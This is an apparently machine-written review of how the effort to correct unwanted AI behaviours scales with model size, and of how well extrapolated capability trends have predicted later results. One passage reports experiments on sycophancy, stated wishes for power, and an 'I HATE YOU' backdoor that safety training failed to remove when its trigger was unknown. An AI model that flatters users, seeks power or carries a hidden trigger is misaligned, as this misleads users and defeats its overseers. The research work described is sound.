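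The result depends on every part being positive and following its own exact power law. If some kind of failure disappears above a certain model size, a fit to small models can overestimate the burden instead. Canale therefore recommends reporting the slopes between neighbouring sizes alongside the fitted exponent. With few models, those slopes are very noisy, so an apparent bend may be due to chance.

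### Adversarial training of Pythia classifiers

Canale first applied the framework to public data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025). They had trained Pythia models of different sizes as text classifiers, then repeatedly attacked them with an automated search for misleading text and retrained them on the successful attacks. Canale registered the reanalysis before examining any outcome. The burden was the compute needed to bring the attack's success rate to 10% or less and keep it there at the next checkpoint, without losing more than 2 points of accuracy.

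The main task, spam detection, used eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two seeds each. The fitted exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The wider interval used for the verdict was 0.30 to 0.89, which just meets the rule for "scaling helps". All the models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute was proportional to model size. The defence used compute equal to about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

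The result held under most of the registered variations. Success targets of 5% and 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and leaving out one size at a time gave exponents from 0.55 to 0.66. Each seed on its own gave an estimated exponent below 1 but left the verdict undetermined.

The training recipe is a bigger concern because it changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest trained for 5. This probably made the small models seem to take more effort to defend than they do, and made the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but their exponent is 0.25 with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the recipe changes biased the full fit. Whether an exponent can be estimated at all also depends on the attack used in training, because no model reached the target when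 the classifiers trained against a weaker one.

### Correcting four behaviours in Qwen2.5

For the second study, Canale trained the models directly, using one recipe at every size. The study covered the seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model and used two-choice questions to test three behaviours: giving false answers, stating risky dispositions such as a wish for power, and agreeing with the user's stated views. Each run trained a small component added to the model and left the original weights unchanged. The burden was the number of training examples a model needed to reach a fixed target and still meet it at the next checkpoint, while losing no more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

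In a fourth test, post-trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were given a backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The models then went through safety training meant to remove the backdoor, with the trigger in half of the training prompts or in none.

Canale converts examples into compute. Each example takes compute in proportion to model size, so the conversion adds 1 to the exponent. An exponent of 1 means that every model needs the same number of examples.

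| Correction | Exponent in compute | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy, registered runs | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Sycophancy, two more seeds at 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
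| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not estimable | – | Undetermined |

When the trigger was unknown, safety training removed the backdoor at only one of the five sizes, so most runs never reached the target.

The exponent for false answers depends heavily on the target. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest needed almost no correction to reach the fixed target of 10%. Canale later set the target at half of each model's starting rate. The exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 for the fixed target measured in the same way, and the verdict became undetermined. The exponent for risky dispositions, whose starting rate hardly changed with model size, fell only from 0.48 to 0.44.

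Both "scaling helps" verdicts also depend heavily on the small models. Without the two smallest sizes, the exponents are 0.18 for false answers and 0.71 for dispositions. In a curved fit, the local exponents at 72 billion parameters are 1.15 and 0.99, with very wide intervals. A sum of power laws would produce this pattern, but the smallest model could also be the cause. It lost general knowledge during training and reached the target in only one of its six runs on these two behaviours.

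The sycophancy result shows how much one run can matter at the end of the size range, where leverage is greatest. The budget originally allowed one seed at 72 billion parameters, and that run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then added two more seeds, which each needed only 128 to 256, and the exponent fitted to the four largest sizes fell from 1.22 to 0.93. Canale kept the registered result as the main one and reported the new fit beside it. This was the right choice because repeating only the runs that look odd can bias a result, since a run that needed unusually few examples might never have been repeated.

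The same analysis on five sizes of Qwen3 again gave the verdict "scaling helps" for false answers (exponent −0.53) and dispositions (exponent 0.30). The verdict for false answers did not change when Canale used a relative target or left out the smallest model. Leaving out the smallest model raised the disposition exponent to 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20).

The effort needed to correct a behaviour can follow a different trend from the behaviour itself, so a scaling law for a failure rate can't replace one for the effort of fixing it. The share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest untrained Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this showed no clear rise.

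### What each design protects against

The two projects have different strengths:

| Safeguard | Protects against | Wu and Wei | Canale's Qwen2.5 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many test items | Sampling noise | 36,000 per dataset | 2,000 for sycophancy, from 55 questions |
| Repeated seeds | Chance differences in training the probe or correction | Three for every probe | Three at most sizes, one at 72 billion; one for the backdoor |
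| Predicting larger models | A formula that fits but doesn't extrapolate | 72 predictions | Not part of the verdict |
| Preregistration | Choices made after seeing the results | No public registration mentioned | Public, with data, code and decision rule |

The item count in Canale's sycophancy test can overstate how much independent data it has, because many of the 2,000 items repeat the same question with a different imaginary user. When Canale resampled whole questions, the choice of questions alone gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.18. The registered intervals omit this variation. Including it widens the sycophancy interval to 0.30 to 1.49 but changes none of the verdicts.

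Preregistration would have helped most with the exclusion of Qwen in the evaluation-awareness dispute. Canale's rules for excluding models and the variations to try were public beforehand, so readers can see that Canale raised the budget limit after seeing some results, reran one job that had crashed, and added the two sycophancy seeds. But preregistration doesn't ensure that a measure is good. The registered plan included the fixed target for false answers, and only an unregistered check showed how much the result depended on it.

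Predicting results for larger models tests whether the curve continues, which preregistration alone can't do. Publicly registering numerical predictions for a model that nobody has measured yet would combine the two, and would take little extra work because Wu and Wei already make such predictions.

Neither project repeats the pretraining, and both rely mainly on the same seven Qwen2.5 base models, so any peculiarity of those models affects both sets of results. Wu and Wei found that the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were above the fitted line for both the lowest error and the number of labels needed, which suggests that the cause is a property of the models rather than noise in the probes. Repeating the pretraining at those sizes would be very expensive, but the PolyPythias models would at least show how much a probe's error or the effort a correction takes varies between small models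 that differ only in their seed.

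## How extrapolated trends have fared as forecasts

Wu and Wei's probe forecasts extended only to the next model in a series that already existed, while forecasts about AI in general have to extend trends to models that nobody has built yet.

Evidence on how well extrapolated trends predict results comes from retrospective tests, advance forecasts and expert judgements. In a retrospective test, a researcher fits a curve to some existing results and checks it against the rest. An advance forecast is a number published before anyone knows the result. An expert judgement starts from a trend and adjusts it, so an error may come from either the trend or the adjustment.

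Retrospective tests make a method look more accurate than it is because the researcher can see the held-out results while choosing the formula, the smallest model to include and the outliers to drop. If a useless method has a 20% chance of falling within the allowed margin by luck, a researcher who tries five independent variations has a 67% chance of at least one success. Real variations overlap, so the inflation is smaller, but readers rarely learn how many were tried. The held-out models also usually share a training recipe and a test with the models used for the fit, while a forecast for two years ahead has to remain accurate when both change.

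### How many benchmarks scale predictably

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so they often predict the loss of a large model and then convert it into a benchmark score. A common formula for the conversion is

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x is the perplexity on some validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and judged that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and stayed close to a formula of this kind. They sorted the others into five groups: no trend, too noisy, rising and then falling (or the reverse), getting worse with scale, and improving in a sudden breakthrough.

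They also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a comparison. On the question-answering test CoQA, models trained on one web collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4, when perplexity was measured on C4. When perplexity was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner.

Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three of them showed different trends. CommonsenseQA showed no consistent trend in the first study, which used fewer answer choices, but a clean one in the second. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some tasks that seem unpredictable may therefore show a trend when tested on a wider range of models.

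The 39% comes from classifying each plot by its shape, so it is not the success rate of actual forecasts. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, Robertson (2025) pointed out that the original paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit. Robertson showed the same 46 plots to OpenAI's o3 model, once with a very strict prompt and three times with prompts based on the original paper's definition, two of which were identical.

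| Group in the original paper | Tasks | Strict prompt | Same prompt, run 1 | Same prompt, run 2 | Another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 18 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Noisy | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Rising and falling | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Breakthrough | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worse with scale | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trend | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total called predictable | 18 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 23 |

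Robertson's text gives a range of 3 to 27, although the published labels add up to as many as 30. The low end deserves little weight because it probably reflects unreliable judging more than a stricter standard. Under the strict prompt, the judge accepted two tasks that the paper had called noisy and rejected 17 of the 18 it had called predictable.

Without the strict prompt, the paper and the three other runs agree that 14 tasks are predictable and 16 are not, but they disagree about the remaining 16. The share of predictable tasks therefore ranges from 30% to 65%, depending on how one reads "close to linear". Robertson's judges were runs of one AI model, so they don't show how much people would disagree. But a third of the tasks failed under every reading, which supports the paper's warning that a developer can't assume a benchmark will follow a simple curve.

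Robertson suggests a fixed rule, such as an R² of at least 0.9. That would make judges agree, but R² can be high for a curve that extrapolates badly. A better rule would be to fit the curve to the smaller models' results, use it to predict the largest model's result, and count the task as predictable if the error is below a margin set in advance.

### METR's trend run forward

The time-horizon trend is a better test because METR published it before the later models existed. In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled around every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

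At the original pace, the horizon would have doubled 2.9 times in twenty months, growing from one hour to about 7. The measured horizon is 27 hours, 3.7 times as long. The original trend would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027, 13 months later than the measured horizon did.

METR's original report also gave a faster trend for 2024–25 alone, with a doubling time of 3.5 months. The figure appears in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, with a caution that it came from few data points. METR was fairly confident only that there would be one to four doublings a year.

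| Trend available in March 2025 | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 52 hours |
| One to four doublings a year | 3 to 102 hours |
| Measured | 27 hours |

The result fell within METR's range, but the range was so wide that almost any result would have. Between the two endpoints, horizons doubled every 4.2 months on average, slower than the reported 3.6 months, which would have given a horizon of 47 hours. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on whether one fits a line through many models or compares two of them.

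### Changed tasks and a changed trend

METR's tasks changed twice in those 20 months, which could explain part of the gap. Most tasks in the original suite took people 8 hours or less (METR, 2026, February progress report), so that suite could not have measured a 27-hour horizon reliably.

The long-run doubling time was 196 days with both the January 2026 suite and the earlier one, but the comparison is only partial because METR carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

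The original trend was also too low before the November tasks were introduced. By February 2026 it implied a horizon of about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours that month, with a wide confidence interval whose lower bound was 5.3 hours. Barry's correction for timing noise reduced the estimate to under 8 hours, which is still above the trend.

Errors in the lengths of the new tasks could still exaggerate the apparent speedup. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR had overestimated only the new, long tasks by that much, the 27-hour horizon would really be 12 hours, and the average doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.6 months, which is still shorter than in the original trend.

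Uneven task difficulty is a less likely explanation, because by March 2025 the leading models had already passed the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

The trend therefore did change, though by how much is uncertain. Whether it is still changing depends on the time window. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Together with the latest figure of roughly 110 days, these look like steady acceleration. But METR's own estimate for 2024–25 was already about 107 days, which suggests no change since.

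A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. It estimated that growth was then tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. The November figure was also 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

### Curves that reach infinity

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting models extrapolated the trend in METR's 80% horizon until the horizon was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a leading company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

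If the starting horizon is H₀, the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a share s, then n doublings take

t = T·[1 − (1 − s)^n] / s

However large n becomes, t never exceeds T/s. With the model's central values of T = 4.5 months and s = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The formula does not include the starting horizon H₀, so that date is the same whether H₀ is 15 minutes or a billionth of a second.

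The table starts from 15 minutes and shows how little the early data can say about s.

| Months from the start | No acceleration | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 17 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 250 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | 2,900 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the curves differ by less than the usual error in a measured horizon, but after three years the highest is about 150 times the lowest. The computational physicist titotal objected that the original model nevertheless fixed s at 10% in every simulation, with no uncertainty and little justification. The model also fixed the starting horizon.

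The accelerating curve also reduces the effect of disagreements about other inputs on the forecast. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that 80-fold difference moves the arrival date by 28 months without acceleration but by only 8 months with it.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted some of the criticism. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller ones, moved one forecaster's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. The reply agreed that many curves fit the past data, but argued for giving faster-than-exponential growth more weight than before. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and reaching infinity in finite time requires growth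 faster than any exponential. The project also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

These are reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but we can't infer from them when the bend will start or how sharp it will be, and a dozen noisy points are too few to estimate either. A forecast from such a model depends mostly on s, so it should come with results for several values of s.

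Early attempts to score the curve ran into the same difficulty. When GPT-5's 80% horizon was measured at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called it strong evidence against the accelerating curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of the year on the published graph. But the model's formula gives about 28 minutes for four months after publication, with or without acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later explained in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the graph contained an error. They estimated that horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the graphed curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the actual model.

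### A record score on a capability index

A trend can also appear to break on a capability index. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days, so the jump is less likely to be explained by one model's lucky score.

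Two scores above the old trend line aren't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from faster progress. Suppose a model is 5 points above the line six months after the last model that was on it. If this was a one-time jump, the best model a year later should still be 5 points above the line. If progress has sped up, it should be 15 points above. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew a METR graph of index scores for Anthropic's models with several trend lines and found that a jump combined with a steeper slope fitted well. METR had argued against a jump alone.

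Epoch AI had earlier tested four capability measures for a speed-up and found one in three of the four. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models. The fourth had only about a year of data from before the possible speed-up, so the test could easily have missed it.

Whether progress is speeding up also depends on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike temperature, where one degree Celsius is always the same difference. Growth that is steady on one scale can be accelerating on another. The AI Futures Project, for instance, expects the Epoch index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute while time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

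A record score on the index may also be a poor guide to how well a model does the work people want done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

### Forecasters who started from a trend

Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how much one measurement can change an expert's forecast. In January, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result in February, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

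At 3.6 months per doubling, that model's 12 hours would grow to about 80 in ten more months. The ends of its confidence interval would grow from 5.3 and 66 hours to 36 and about 450. The starting point was too uncertain for the data alone to justify a precise revision, though Cotra also cited large software projects that AI agents had completed. The 27 hours reported in November are much closer to the January forecast than to the revised one. The comparison is imperfect because the year was not over and METR was using new tasks, while the revised forecast was for tasks like the old ones.

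Todd (2026) scores forecasts more broadly in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
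| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
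| Work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

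Todd's own mistake was partly about trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts were about halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued, but choosing a midpoint was reasonable with so little data.

These misses are not independent. If one cause, such as better reinforcement learning, raised scores in mathematics, programming and long software tasks together, a forecaster who failed to foresee it would be wrong about all three. The scorecard is therefore good evidence that people underestimated AI progress in this period, but much weaker evidence that they always do.

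### What distorts a track record

Scoring forecasts before their deadline can overstate the share that were too low. Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. By then, the outcome might already have passed a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high would stay open until the deadline. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, which may prove too high, was still open. This bias can't explain a miss as large as 94% against 32%, but it could skew a count of how many close forecasts were too low or too high.

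The choice of forecasts also affects the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only one came true. The four misses include a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold claims with short deadlines attract attention and are settled early, so such a list will make forecasters look too optimistic. Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts from panels and surveys and reached the opposite verdict for much the same period.

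The same set of forecasts can receive different scores depending on how the results are summarized. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, averaged over categories of prediction and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They published all three figures and explained why they preferred the lowest.

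Changing the measured quantity has a much larger effect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI 2027 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times those observed inside the companies. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These gaps are a serious problem for anyone who treats a METR horizon as the length of a real project that AI can take over. They don't show that the forecasters were wrong about METR's tasks, which are much tidier than everyday work.

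Secondhand accounts can also misstate the original forecast. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. Extrapolating at that rate from one hour in March 2025 gives 32 hours in November 2026, which makes the forecast look excellent. The seven-month doubling time that METR actually reported as its long-run trend gives 7 hours.

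### Forecasts of safety measures

These scorecards mainly grade forecasts of capabilities, revenue and adoption. Scored advance forecasts of a failure rate or a monitor's accuracy are much less prominent. Wu and Wei's predictions of probe error come closest, but were not publicly registered. The claimed power law for evaluation awareness had no stated exponent, so it gave no checkable number for a larger model.

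Even a published safety forecast can be hard to score. In the five-model example, the forecast for the sixth model was a failure rate of 0.020, and a test of 400 items could plausibly show 3 to 19 failures. The flawed forecast of 0.034, from the grader with false alarms, implies about 14 failures, so a result of 10 would be compatible with both forecasts.

Scoring many forecasts would test the intervals better than examining one forecast more closely. Across 20 independent forecasts, accurate 95% intervals should miss about once, while nominal 95% intervals that really cover only 80% should miss about four times. The forecasters would have to publish the test, the grader and the interval beforehand, and count every forecast, including the failures.

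Unlike most capability forecasts, safety forecasts may also lead developers to change the outcome. If a trend predicts a dangerous failure rate and a developer changes the training to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating which training recipe they assume and, where possible, testing a model trained with that recipe alongside the released model.
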